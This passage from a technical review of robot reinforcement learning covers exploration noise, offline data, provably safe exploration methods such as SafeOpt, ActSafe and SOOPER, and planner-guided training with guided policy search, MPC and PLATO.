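Limiting the size of the commands would remove the 81 outliers but leave nearly all the shaking. Raffin and colleagues had this problem with a humanoid robot's neck, which is moved by four tendons. They limited the force in each tendon to between 10 and 40 newtons and each change in force to 5 newtons, but still had to stop the run with fresh noise early because the rapid changes were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them.

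Their solution lies between the two methods. The computer makes the random error a function of the state and draws a new function every n commands, so the same state gets the same error until the next draw. With n = 1 the error is fresh noise, and with n equal to the length of the rollout it resembles a held change of parameters. The neck learned in two hours with this method and reached its target positions to within 3 mm on average. In simulation, drawing a new function every eight commands gave returns similar to or better than those from fresh noise, with smaller jumps between commands.

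López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, studied noise that drifts gradually instead of jumping. They trained a simulated arm and a simulated hand 6,000 times on four tasks. "Red" noise, the most slowly varying kind they tested, reduced jerk to about a third of its level with fresh noise, and final success rates were not significantly different. But when noise alone drove the arm, red noise carried the gripper an average of 61 cm from its starting point, compared with 25 cm for fresh noise. They warn that such noise can push a robot to the limits of its workspace. On hardware, it would reduce joint wear but increase the risk of collisions, though they have not yet tested it on a real robot.

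They also found that the method of Raffin and colleagues learned worst of the 50 they compared, but they drew a new error function only once per rollout. Raffin and colleagues had good results when they drew one every eight commands, so the finding is a weaker objection to their method than it seems.

In the experience of Deisenroth and colleagues, fresh noise sometimes makes the search less likely to get stuck on a policy that is better only than similar ones. Changing parameters works best when there are few of them, and Peters and Neumann, in *Policy Search*, put the limit at about 100. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) extended this method to neural networks and often got better results than with noise in the actions. Fresh noise is still common, according to *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (López, Ernst and colleagues, 2026).

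### Whether recorded data can replace exploration

The robot need not try an action if someone has already tried it and recorded the result. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards, with no new trials. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists three ways to improve on the recorded behaviour: applying what worked in one place to similar places, imitating the good runs and ignoring the bad ones, and joining good parts of different runs. If one robot crossed gravel well but stumbled on a ramp, and another did the opposite, the learner can combine the two successes.

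The method fails for actions that are absent from the record. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the learner may have no way to discover highly rewarded behaviour if the data contain no examples of it. The learner has to predict the results of actions that nobody took, and the search for a high return draws it towards the actions whose results it predicts least accurately.

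Suppose the recorded strides are between 10 and 20 cm long, and the return rises by 2 points with each extra centimetre. A straight line fits the record perfectly and predicts a much higher return for a stride of 40 cm. On the real floor the feet slip at 25 cm, but the record contains no strides that long. *RENEW* (2026) describes the same failure in learned models of physics, where a policy that plans with the model exploits its unreliable predictions. A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the recorded behaviour, but this also rules out any better behaviour further away.

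Demonstrations cover an even narrower range of situations, like those of the driver whose wheels never leave the road. One solution is to add the missing situations. Barto and Dietterich mention ALVINN, an early self-driving project that generated artificial examples of a car far out of position, so nobody had to drive off the road.

In *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with robot arms. While one person operated the robot, another disturbed the task, for example by taking a packed item back out of its box, and the operator carried on from there. On a real packing task, these recordings contained 125 different moves of objects between locations, compared with 72 in the same number of hours of ordinary demonstrations. The resulting policy packed all the groceries in 12 of 20 trials, while a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations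 did so in 4, so better data can replace some of the robot's own exploration.

Kshitiz and colleagues then let both policies practise on the robot, each imitating its own successful rollouts until it had collected 20. The policy trained with disturbances needed 28 rollouts, and its success rate rose from 60% to 85%. The other policy needed 82 rollouts and stayed at 20%, although it packed more of the items. It still knocked over or dropped the hand soap in 12 of 20 trials, and Kshitiz and colleagues concluded that practice had reinforced its grasping failures. With 20 trials per test, the final gap between the policies is too large to be luck, but the rise from 60% to 85% could be partly luck.

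A policy that copies demonstrations can also lose the variety it needs for later learning. According to *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025), the copy must give some probability to every action the demonstrator might take. Otherwise, in some cases, it cannot match the demonstrator even after further learning. If the probability is small, learning is still slow, as with the robot that pushed left 99% of the time. Kshitiz and colleagues tested the paper's method of broadening the copy in simulated packing and found that it succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary copying. But they tested it before any further learning, which is what the method is meant to help.

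Other recent experiments show how much demonstrations can leave unlearned. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026), real robots started with policies trained on ten demonstrations per task. Practice raised their success rates by 70 to 95 percentage points, to between 70% and 100%. With so few demonstrations to start from, recording more might have achieved part of that gain.

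That explanation is less convincing for the robot that Gao and colleagues trained. After 1,500 demonstrations, it capped a pen in only 8% of trials. After 250 rollouts on the robot, 50 of them with the frozen policy, it succeeded in 83%. Its success rate rose from 30% to 90% at opening a box, and from 39% to 94% at throwing an object into a bin, which the human demonstrators had managed only about half the time. People also stepped in to correct the robot during practice, so the improvement did not come from exploration alone.

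The success rate for box opening fell to 20% after 150 rollouts, then rose. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop to exploration, but it was one fewer success in ten trials, which could easily be chance.

They also restricted the learner to small corrections of the demonstrated movement, which they considered already close to working. This keeps the robot's experiments near familiar behaviour, but it also limits what the robot can learn. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that small corrections may not be enough when the original policy has a systematic error.

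## What can be proved about staying safe while learning

A robot that can't tell rubber from tile has to try a gait to find out whether it is better. If a trial can break the robot, the same argument implies a limit that no algorithm can remove by itself. Suppose engineers know that a robot's slow gait is safe and earns 70 per rollout, but nobody has tried its fast gait, which might earn 90 or might snap a leg. The only way to find out is to try the fast gait, so a learner that must never break the robot in either case can never try it. If the fast gait is in fact safe and earns 90, the learner earns 20 less than it could on every rollout.

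Accepting a small risk changes little. Suppose the learner is allowed to break the robot in at most 1% of training runs. Until it tries the fast gait, its experience is the same whether that gait breaks the robot or works better, so the chance that it ever tries the gait is also the same. That chance can't exceed 1% if the gait breaks the robot, so it can't exceed 1% if the gait works better, and the learner then misses the better gait in at least 99% of training runs.

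Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a general version. In each round the learner chooses an action a, suffers a loss and gets a noisy measurement of a safety function f(a), which must not rise above zero. The learner knows only a family of functions that contains f. Suppose there is a set P of safe actions such that, even if the learner knew f exactly on P, every action outside P would still be unsafe under some function in the family that matches f on P. Suppose also that the best action in P is worse by at least c than the best safe action overall. Then any learner that respects the limit in every round with high probability has a regret of at least cT after T rounds. In the example with two gaits, c is 20, so the regret after 1,000 rollouts is at least 20,000.

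Even an easily learned f can be impossible to learn safely. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which an action is a list of motor commands, the safety function f is a weighted sum of the commands with unknown weights, and the only action known to be safe is to send zero to every motor. Ordinary linear regression could find the weights from a few varied commands. But the weighted sum of zeros is zero whatever the weights are, so the learner gets no information about them and has to keep sending zeros.

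### What "safe" means in a theorem

This argument does not apply to theorems about safe exploration, because they assume some prior knowledge. Safe exploration means that safety limits hold during every trial, not only after training. The theorems also differ in what they guarantee.

Many use a constrained Markov decision process. Each action has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for every collision, and the learner looks for the policy π that will

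maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost of a rollout and d is a budget. Keeping the two separate means that a high reward cannot pay for a collision. Many training methods for this problem respect the budget only at the end. Safe exploration requires J_c ≤ d for every policy that the robot runs along the way.

Sridharan and Yoo require a stricter guarantee, that f(a) ≤ 0 in all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, a training run has at most a 1% chance of containing any constraint violation. They also analyse a looser guarantee, in which only the sum of f over all rounds has to stay small. The impossibility no longer holds in that case. The learner may try any action that could still be safe, and if the family of safety functions is simple enough, both its regret and its total violation grow more slowly than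 the number of rounds. This guarantee suits a limit on energy use, where low use in some rounds can make up for high use in others. It is not enough to protect a robot from breaking a leg, because later safe rounds don't undo the damage.

A robot can respect a limit at every step and still be in danger, for example when it is toppling over but has not yet hit the floor. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) summarises a different test, which Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012. Under this test, a policy is safe if, with high probability, the robot can return to a known set of safe states. Moldovan and Abbeel's method does not guarantee how much the robot will explore. Turchetta and colleagues combine the test with a limit at every step, so an action counts as safe only if it respects the limit, the robot can reach it through safe actions,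 and a safe way back remains afterwards.

### Enlarging a known safe set

According to Turchetta and colleagues, a learner must be given a few actions that are known to be safe, or it may fail on its first trial. It also needs some regularity, meaning that similar actions are similarly safe, or it could learn nothing about other actions from a successful trial.

SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, uses both to enlarge a safe set. Let q(x) be the safety margin at parameter setting x, so that x is safe when q(x) is at least zero. Suppose the margin can change by at most L per unit of x, a property called Lipschitz continuity. If z is in the safe set and l(z) is a cautious lower estimate of its margin, the learner may add any x for which

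l(z) − L · |x − z| ≥ 0

If the robot measures a margin of 0.5 and the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of parameter, it can safely change the parameter by 0.5/2 = 0.25, where the margin is at worst zero. If the measurement could be wrong by 0.1, the true margin could be as low as 0.4, so the safe step shrinks to 0.2.

After the step, the robot measures again. Suppose the measurements are exact and the true margin is 0.5 − x, so the real limit is at x = 0.5. The robot moves from 0 to 0.25, where it measures a margin of 0.25 and can move another 0.125. Each step covers half the remaining distance. After five steps, the robot is within 0.016 of the limit and has never crossed it.

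The safety of this procedure depends on L. If the margin can actually change by 4 per unit, the setting at 0.25 could have a margin of −0.5, and the error may become apparent only when the robot breaks something. The rule also can't get past a range of unsafe settings. If the settings between 0.5 and 0.9 are unsafe, the robot never reaches a better setting at 1, even if that setting is safe.

SafeOpt explores the whole boundary of the safe set, including parts irrelevant to the task. Turchetta and colleagues use fewer trials by letting an ordinary learning algorithm propose a setting and then checking only whether that setting is safe. Engineers have used methods of this kind on real machines, including a flying robot. But *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) notes that these methods work only for policies with a few parameters, such as the gains of a simple motor controller.

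Sridharan and Yoo show how regret depends on the size of the initial safe set when the safety function is linear. If every action of length up to b is known to be safe and an action has n components, the regret after T rounds is at most about (n/b) · √T, leaving out constants and a logarithm. Their algorithm takes the action that an ordinary learner would choose from everything that might be safe, then shrinks it towards zero until it is certainly safe. The best earlier guarantee grew as T^(2/3), which for 10,000 rounds is 464, compared with 100 for √T. Halving b doubles the bound, which grows without limit as b approaches zero, where the only action known to be safe is doing nothing.

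### Safe sets of whole policies

A neural network policy has too many parameters to test in small steps. ActSafe, an algorithm by As and colleagues, instead learns a model of the robot's physics from its rollouts. The model predicts the next state and how uncertain that prediction is, so it describes a set of physical laws consistent with the data. ActSafe runs a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within the budget under the worst of these laws.

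Learning starts from at least one policy that is known to be safe. In the first phase, ActSafe ignores the task and picks the permitted policy that will take the robot through the states where the model is most uncertain. As the data make the model more precise, the worst case becomes less severe and more policies fall within the budget. In the second phase, ActSafe looks for the permitted policy with the highest return.

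As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the robot runs stays within the expected-cost budget. After a finite number of rollouts, the final policy is also within ε of the best policy reachable by enlarging the initial safe set. The number of rollouts required may be enormous. Their formula for it contains the sixth power of the rollout's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

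In simulated tests on a pendulum and on a pole balanced on a cart, ActSafe never broke the safety limits while exploring for ten rollouts. A version that used the model's average prediction did break them. The full version's caution led to a lower final reward.

For tasks controlled from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the exact statistical model with neural networks. They considered it impractical to guarantee safety with randomly initialised networks and no other knowledge, so they let the robot collect data for 200,000 steps before enforcing any limit. These steps made up less than 5% of the training data and were harmless in a simulator. On a real robot making 50 decisions a second, the same number of steps would take 67 minutes with no safety limits enforced, which is more than half the time the Minitaur needed to learn to walk.

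### SOOPER

A robot running ActSafe can do its task badly throughout the first phase. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SOOPER algorithm, which avoids this phase by working on the task from the start. SOOPER relies on a fallback policy, a cautious controller that is available before learning starts and takes over when the learner's next action looks risky. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator or from recorded data, with a penalty wherever the simulator or the data may be unreliable.

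SOOPER also learns a model of the physics, made up of several neural networks that each predict the next state. The spread of their predictions, σ, measures the uncertainty. SOOPER uses this model to estimate Q(s, a), the total cost if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the fallback policy for the rest of the rollout. To make the estimate pessimistic, it adds λσ to the cost of every step, where λ converts uncertainty into cost.

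Before each action, the computer adds Q to the cost that the rollout has already incurred. If the total is below the budget d, the robot takes the learner's action; otherwise, the fallback policy acts. Suppose the budget is 10 and the rollout has cost 4 so far. If Q is 5, the total is 9 and the learner's action goes ahead, but if Q is 7, the total is 11 and the fallback policy acts. (The actual algorithm also discounts later costs.) Q is calculated as if the learner gets only one more action, so there should always be enough budget left for the fallback policy to finish the rollout.

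The learner trains in rollouts simulated with the model. A simulated rollout ends as soon as the fallback policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback policy would earn from there. If that estimate is 40 and a safe route past the obstacle would earn 70, the learner gets more reward by finding the safe route. It also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Real rollouts through those states make the model more accurate, which lowers Q and leaves the learner in control more often.

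Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The first is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every rollout. The second limits the total regret over N rollouts to a constant times

Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the robot's observations could possibly reveal about the physics. If Γ stayed the same, four times as many rollouts would double the total regret and halve the average. In fact Γ grows with N, and the average falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than roughly the seventh root of N. It does so if the physics is smooth enough.

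Both theorems require the model's stated uncertainty to be honest, so that the true physics lies within its error bounds. They also assume that:

- the random disturbances at each step are independent and Gaussian
- the next state, the reward and the cost change at a limited rate as the state and action change, and the engineer knows the limits
- the physics belongs to a known class of smooth functions, with a known bound on its complexity
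- the fallback policy stays within the budget under every version of the physics that is possible before learning starts.

Under these assumptions, the two-worlds argument no longer applies. The fallback policy gives the robot something safe to do in either world, and smoothness lets it work out from familiar states whether an unfamiliar one is dangerous. For a walking robot, smoothness is the hardest assumption to accept. The sudden foot contacts that make simulated slopes unreliable also mean that any valid limit on the rate of change would be very large, and a learner that used it would hardly move.

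The theorem also requires a lot of pessimism. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the largest cost per step is 1, there are four state variables, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1. The theorem's formula then makes λ about 3,000 times β, the number of σ's by which the model may be wrong. If β is at least 1, an uncertainty of 0.001 would add at least three times the largest real cost to each step. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues treated λ as an adjustable setting and found that lower values gave higher returns. The theorem therefore supports SOOPER's design but doesn't guarantee the safety of the version they ran. The evidence for that version comes from its experimental results.

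The main simulated comparison used five tasks. Wendl and colleagues trained each fallback policy with slightly wrong physics, such as a different motor strength, and then let the learner continue with the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and its returns matched or beat those of every rival that also stayed within budget. The rivals were SAILR, which also has a fallback policy, and two standard methods for constrained problems that offer no guarantee during learning. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when random errors of up to 0.25 were added to commands that range from −1 to 1. Each cost was an average over 128 rollouts, so these tests measured the expected cost, not the cost of the worst rollout.

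Another experiment tested how much the fallback policy helps with learning. The task was to steer to a small target, and the fallback policy came from the same task with a larger target. A hand-written rule that braked was also safe, but the robot learned more slowly with it. When the learner started from scratch, it did not master the task within 200 rollouts with either fallback. The fallback policy therefore keeps the robot safe and also gives it a starting point for learning, much as a demonstrated movement does.

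Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car, which makes 60 decisions a second. The car had to get around three tyres to reach a goal, despite delays in its steering and in the cameras that tracked it. The fallback policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the learned policy ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the constraint throughout. They repeated the test with a fallback policy trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without violating the constraint.

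### Testing a policy on many possible worlds

ActSafe and SOOPER need the worst case over infinitely many versions of the physics, which a computer can only approximate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee et al., 2026) instead draws a finite number of versions at random. A policy may run only if its expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every version drawn. With enough samples, at least one is probably close to the true physics, in which case a policy that passes in all of them is also safe on the real robot.

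Their formula for the number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how wrong the initial model can be, and φ grows as the match has to be closer. With B and φ both equal to 1 and δ equal to 0.01, four state variables require about 1,860 samples and eight require about 750,000. Vignola and colleagues accept that the number can be large and report that far fewer were enough in practice.

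They also changed how the robot explores. Instead of using SOOPER's bonus for uncertain states, which needs careful tuning, they require each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the best policy for the task already does this, the robot does no extra exploring. Training stops when no permitted policy can meet the requirement, because there is little left to learn. They prove that this happens after a finite number of rollouts and that the final policy is close to the best one in the part of the safe set connected to the starting policies. Like SafeOpt, the method can't reach a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one.

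In two simulated tasks, the method stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that checked only the average model violated it in both. Vignola and colleagues then trained a real race car, also at 60 decisions a second, after preparing the model with recorded drives. Over three training runs, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while a version that relied on the average cost estimate had higher costs. Three runs are few, but the result agrees with the simulations and with those of As and colleagues, in which learners that ignored the model's uncertainty were also less safe.

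### What an expected-cost budget leaves open

The race cars could hit some tyres and still stay within the budget. In Wendl and colleagues' experiment, each collision counted against the budget by an amount equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used little of it and doubling the speed quadrupled the amount used. This is a sensible measure for a toy car among tyres, where slow contact does no harm.

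A limit on the average can also allow rare disasters. Suppose a policy counts as safe if it falls, on average, at most once in a hundred rollouts. Over the 400 rollouts that the Minitaur needed, policies that just met this limit would make the robot fall four times on average. To keep the chance of even one fall in 400 rollouts below 1%, the limit would have to be about 0.000025 falls per rollout. Confirming such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 120,000 rollouts without a fall, which at 18 seconds each is 25 days of continuous walking.

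SOOPER's rule counts the cost incurred so far, so a car that has driven perfectly still has its whole budget near the end and may take a risk there that it would have had to avoid after an earlier bump. This is acceptable if costs add up, as wear does, but makes little sense if one event can destroy the machine.

Both race-car methods also assume a reset before every rollout, so someone has to put the car back each time. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. name the same two open problems: learning without resets, and guarantees that apply to particular states instead of to an average.

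### A limit that holds at every step

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) studies the strictest kind of safety, in which no state may break the limit. Its model lists every next state that could follow each state and action. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state respects the limit and every possible next state is still in the zone. A robot in the zone can therefore always find another safe action.

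For example, suppose a robot can push a cart towards the edge of a table or leave it still. Under the initial model, a push moves the cart between 5 and 15 cm. When the cart is 12 cm from the edge, a push is outside the zone because it might send the cart over the edge. When the cart is 20 cm away, a push is allowed, and the robot finds that it moves the cart 9 cm. If continuity guarantees that a push from 12 cm will differ from this by at most 1 cm, it will move the cart at most 10 cm, so the robot can add that push to the zone.

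The learner alternates between exploring the whole zone to make the model more precise and using the better model to enlarge the zone. Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the model's uncertainty never grows. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process stops after a finite number of rounds at what they call an equilibrium. At that point, the zone is the largest that can be shown to be safe using the model, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow.

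They also prove that some form of continuity is necessary. To enlarge the zone, the learner has to rule out a bad outcome for some action outside it, but all its data come from inside. Without an assumption linking the inside to the outside, it can never rule that outcome out, as in the two-worlds argument. Even with continuity, the final zone can be smaller than the truly safe one. For example, the learner may never push the cart from 9.5 cm, although a push from there might move it only 9 cm.

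The guarantee assumes that there is no randomness and that someone can start the robot in any state. Finding the most precise model is as hard as a well-known problem with no known fast solution, so the practical version approximates it. In simulations of classic control tasks, that version violated no constraints and reached equilibrium within a few rounds. These tasks are much simpler than walking, where slippery floors and noisy sensors make the list of possible next states long.

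### Abstaining or asking for help

If a robot always has a harmless action available, it can take that action in situations it doesn't understand. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies a learner that sees a new situation in each round and either commits, by running a policy it already has, or abstains, for a reward of zero. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there.

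Some caution is necessary. Liaw and Plaut prove that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms explore this way, since they begin by trying every option once.

But caution can't help if every situation is unfamiliar. The proof again uses two worlds. Suppose each of T situations lies at distance T from the familiar one. Committing always earns 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad one. An algorithm that always abstains gives up T in the good world, and one that commits even once loses at least LT − 1 in the bad one. Averaged over the two worlds, any algorithm's regret is at least the smaller of T/2 and (LT − 1)/2. With 1,000 rounds and L = 1, that is about half a point per round.

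When the situations come from a fixed distribution, a simple rule does better in the long run. The learner always abstains beyond a distance of ln T. Within that distance, it divides situations into small groups and commits in each group until the results show that committing there is harmful. The average regret per round approaches zero as T grows.

This rule allows limited mistakes. With 10,000 rounds and L = 1, the trusted distance is about 9.2, so a single commitment can lose about 9. On a robot, an engineer would have to set the scale so that a loss of 9 means damage that can be repaired. The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful. A learner that always abstains has a regret of at most T. Even if just one number describes the situation, Liaw and Plaut's bound does not fall below T until about 24 million rounds, ignoring constants. The rule may do much better than its bound,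 but for a robot that learns in hours, the theorem does not guarantee a better result than always abstaining.

Abstaining also requires an action that is safe in every situation. A car can brake and an arm on a table can usually stop, but a walking robot in mid-stride will fall if its motors stop. Its safe alternative has to be a controller that can recover its balance. Safety filters, which alter individual actions that look unsafe, need a safe alternative too.

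Another approach is to let the learner ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Liaw and Plaut describe a growing body of theory on this approach and report that it gives regret guarantees even when some mistakes are irreversible. In the example with two gaits, the mentor would say whether the fast gait breaks the leg, so the robot would not have to find out by trying it. The theory assumes that a capable mentor is available, which Liaw and Plaut consider costly or impractical for large numbers of machines. On a walking robot, the questions would also have to be about whole gaits or manoeuvres, not single commands.

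## Simulated experiments in which a planner acts for the untrained policy

A human mentor can approve a gait or a manoeuvre, but cannot assess 50 commands a second. A computer program can do this if it has a model of the robot's physics and the positions of the robot and the obstacles. The program can also control the robot during training, so that the untrained policy never has to.

### Guided policy search

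Guided policy search uses such a program to supply the labels that policy search normally lacks. The engineer defines a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. For each of several starting situations, an optimiser finds a low-cost trajectory and a simple controller that keeps the robot close to it. This is easier than finding a whole policy, because each controller has to work from only one starting situation. Supervised learning then trains a neural network to give the same commands as the controllers.

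Copying the controllers once may not be enough. Suppose a drone has to fly past a tree. The optimiser steers it 10 degrees left from three starting points and 10 degrees right from a fourth. If the sensor readings are nearly the same in all four cases, a network that minimises squared error will learn the average, 5 degrees left, and the drone may clip the tree.

The remedy is to penalise the controllers for differing from the network. If the penalty is squared, a left turn of 10 degrees, which differs from the network's command by 5 degrees, has a penalty of 25, while a right turn of 10 degrees differs by 15 and has a penalty of 225. If the penalty has enough weight, the optimiser moves the fourth trajectory to the left as well. The network's average then becomes 10 degrees to the left, and the drone clears the tree.

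Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, derive the method from a single constrained problem:

minimise E_p[ c(τ) ] subject to p(a | s) = π(a | s; θ) in every state

Here p stands for the simple controllers and c(τ) is the total cost of a rollout. When the constraint holds, the controllers and the policy behave identically, so this is the original policy search problem in another form. The algorithm approaches the constraint gradually by repeating four steps:

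1. For each start, find the controller that minimises the expected sum of c(s, a) − λ·a + ν·KL(p ‖ π).
2. Run the controllers and record what the sensors measured.
3. Train the network to reproduce the controllers' commands from the sensor readings.
4. Adjust λ in proportion to the difference that remains between the controllers' average commands and the network's.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are the same. The weight of the KL penalty is ν. The term with λ also penalizes each command, by an amount that keeps changing for as long as the planner and the policy differ.

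Step 3 is a regression that weights each error according to how steeply the cost rises when the command is slightly wrong. The network therefore fits the controllers most closely where precision matters, such as right beside the tree.

Levine and colleagues used this method on a real PR2, a two-armed research robot. Their network had 92,000 parameters and turned camera images into torques for the seven joints of one arm, 20 times a second. The robot learned to screw a cap onto a bottle, hang up a coat hanger, fit a block into a shape-sorting cube and hook a toy hammer under a nail. Learning each task took 156 to 288 five-second trials, or 13 to 24 minutes of movement, plus about 1,000 images to train the network's vision. With objects in their training positions, success rates ranged from 89% for the bottle cap to 100% for the coat hanger.

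The optimiser required the bottle's exact position, while the finished network had to find the bottle by camera. During training, the robot therefore held the bottle in its left gripper, and the computer calculated the bottle's position from the left arm's joint angles. Levine and colleagues covered that arm with cloth so that the network could not learn to detect the arm instead of the bottle.

The simple controllers, not the network, controlled the arm while the robot collected this data, but they were also learning. Levine and colleagues had no physics model at the start, so they fitted local models to the recorded movements and limited how much each controller could change between rounds. The first controllers were poor, which is tolerable for an arm that can miss a bottle and try again, but a drone with a poor controller may fly into a wall.

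### A planner that corrects itself during the flight

For drones, Zhang and colleagues replaced the simple controllers with MPC. A simple controller follows a plan computed before take-off. If the model behind the plan is wrong, the drone drifts off the route, and the controller's corrections fit the modeled drone, which differs slightly from the real one. MPC replans from the drone's actual state at every step, so it can correct the drift before it grows.

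MPC plans only a short way ahead, so it is bad at finding a route around an obstacle. A slower optimiser therefore plans the whole route first. MPC then tracks the states along that route, with a penalty for commands that differ from the network's.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone modelled on a 1.5 kg commercial quadrotor. The planner received the full state, including the drone's position, which motion-capture cameras could supply in a real training hall. The network received speeds, orientation and the readings of 30 laser rangefinders, but not the position, so once trained it could fly in places without those cameras.

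One training scene contained a single cylinder, and the other was a straight hallway 5 metres wide. The drone started from 18 positions in the cylinder scene and 6 in the hallway. It flew four times from each position in each of five rounds, for a total of 360 rollouts in the cylinder scene and 120 in the hallway. Each rollout lasted 7.5 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the planner wrong models of the drone. They made the drone heavier than it was in the model, changed the speed of the two rotors on one side by 8%, or rounded every number in the model to one significant digit. The table compares the full method with a version that used controllers computed before the flight.

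| Error in the model | Crashes without MPC, cylinder | Crashes without MPC, hallway | Crashes with the full method, both scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 g of extra weight | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% rotor bias | 46 | 76 | 0 |
| Rounded numbers | too many to finish | too many to finish | 0 |

With the rotor bias, the version without MPC crashed in about one rollout in eight near the cylinder and nearly two in three in the hallway. The differences between the two versions are too large to be due to chance. With an accurate model, though, they were almost equally safe, so the benefit of MPC was that it coped with a wrong model.

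A third version used MPC with the ordinary task cost instead of following the planned route. It also did not crash with the rotor bias in either scene, so most of the safety came from the frequent replanning. Following the route mattered more for the quality of the finished network. With the rounded model, networks from the full method flew through a simulated forest for an average of 60 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for networks from the third version.

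### What zero crashes can show

Zero crashes in 360 rollouts does not mean that the crash rate is zero. If each rollout has a probability p of ending in a crash, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no crash in n rollouts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. This gives about 0.8% for 360 rollouts and 2.5% for the hallway's 120 rollouts.

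A crash rate of 0.8% is still high for a real machine. Over the 400 rollouts that the Minitaur needed to learn to walk, it would give a 96% chance of at least one crash. A single set of 360 simulations can't rule out a rate this high, though it doesn't show that the rate is this high either.

Combining all four models and both scenes gives 1,920 rollouts without a crash, which lowers the upper limit on the average crash rate to about 0.16%. But the rollouts are not fully independent because they reused the same 24 starting positions, so they provide less information than 1,920 flights from new positions would.

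### DAgger and PLATO

The method of Zhang and colleagues is also limited in practice because it needs an exact reset to one of the same starting states before each rollout. *PLATO* (Kahn, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot learning to move through a crowd, where the same people would have to walk the same paths every time. Its method, PLATO (policy learning using adaptive trajectory optimization), needs no resets. It also addresses the problem in Barto and Dietterich's driving example, where a learner that copies a driver makes mistakes that lead to situations missing from the examples.

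An earlier solution to the copying problem is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm from 2011. It lets the learner drive and asks the teacher what the right command would have been in each situation. At first the teacher has most of the control, and then its share, β, shrinks towards zero:

β · teacher + (1 − β) · learner

The copied driver would go off the road, and the teacher would supply the steering command that leads back. The learner then has labels for exactly the situations it gets into. But it collects those labels by driving off the road, which on a real robot means that a partially trained policy is in control.

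With PLATO, the planner always has control, but it steers a little more like the learner than it otherwise would. At every step it looks for the behaviour q that minimises

J(q | s) + λ · KL(q ‖ π)

where J is the expected cost from the current state onward, π is the learner's policy and λ now sets how strongly the planner should imitate the learner. The penalty covers only the current command. To include later ones, the planner would have to predict what the learner's sensors will measure, and it has no model of the sensors.

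Suppose the planner alone would turn the drone 10 degrees and the learner would fly straight on. If the planner's objective is to minimize k(a − 10)², where a is the turn in degrees, and a penalty of λa² is added for departing from the learner's action, the drone turns 10k/(k + λ) degrees. In open space, where a wrong turn does little harm, k and λ might both be 1. The drone then turns 5 degrees and gets into a situation that the learner might have caused. Near a tree, where following the learner is dangerous, k might be 9, and the drone turns 9 degrees.

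The labels come from a second plan without the penalty. In both cases the label is a 10-degree turn, although the drone turned less. If λ is zero, PLATO is ordinary copying of the planner. As λ grows without limit, it approaches the version of DAgger in which the learner has full control.

Kahn and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of the finished policy over T steps:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + δ · √ε · O(T) + O(1)

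J(π*) is the planner's cost, and ε is an upper bound on the learner's error in reproducing the labels. δ is the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the planner takes over afterwards. O(T) means a quantity that grows at most in proportion to T. With plain copying, the bound grows with T².

How useful the bound is depends on whether the planner can recover from mistakes. Suppose a rollout has 150 steps, each costing at most 1, and √ε is 0.01. If the planner can recover from any mistake at a cost of 3, the middle term is about 4.5, leaving out constants. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the flight, δ may be 150, and the bound is useless because the term becomes 225, more than the worst possible total.

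The proof also assumes that the learner's error stays below ε in situations that only the learner would reach. Training ensures this only for situations that the planner visited. If the planner stays close to the learner, the two reach similar situations, but not necessarily the same ones.

### How often the drone crashed

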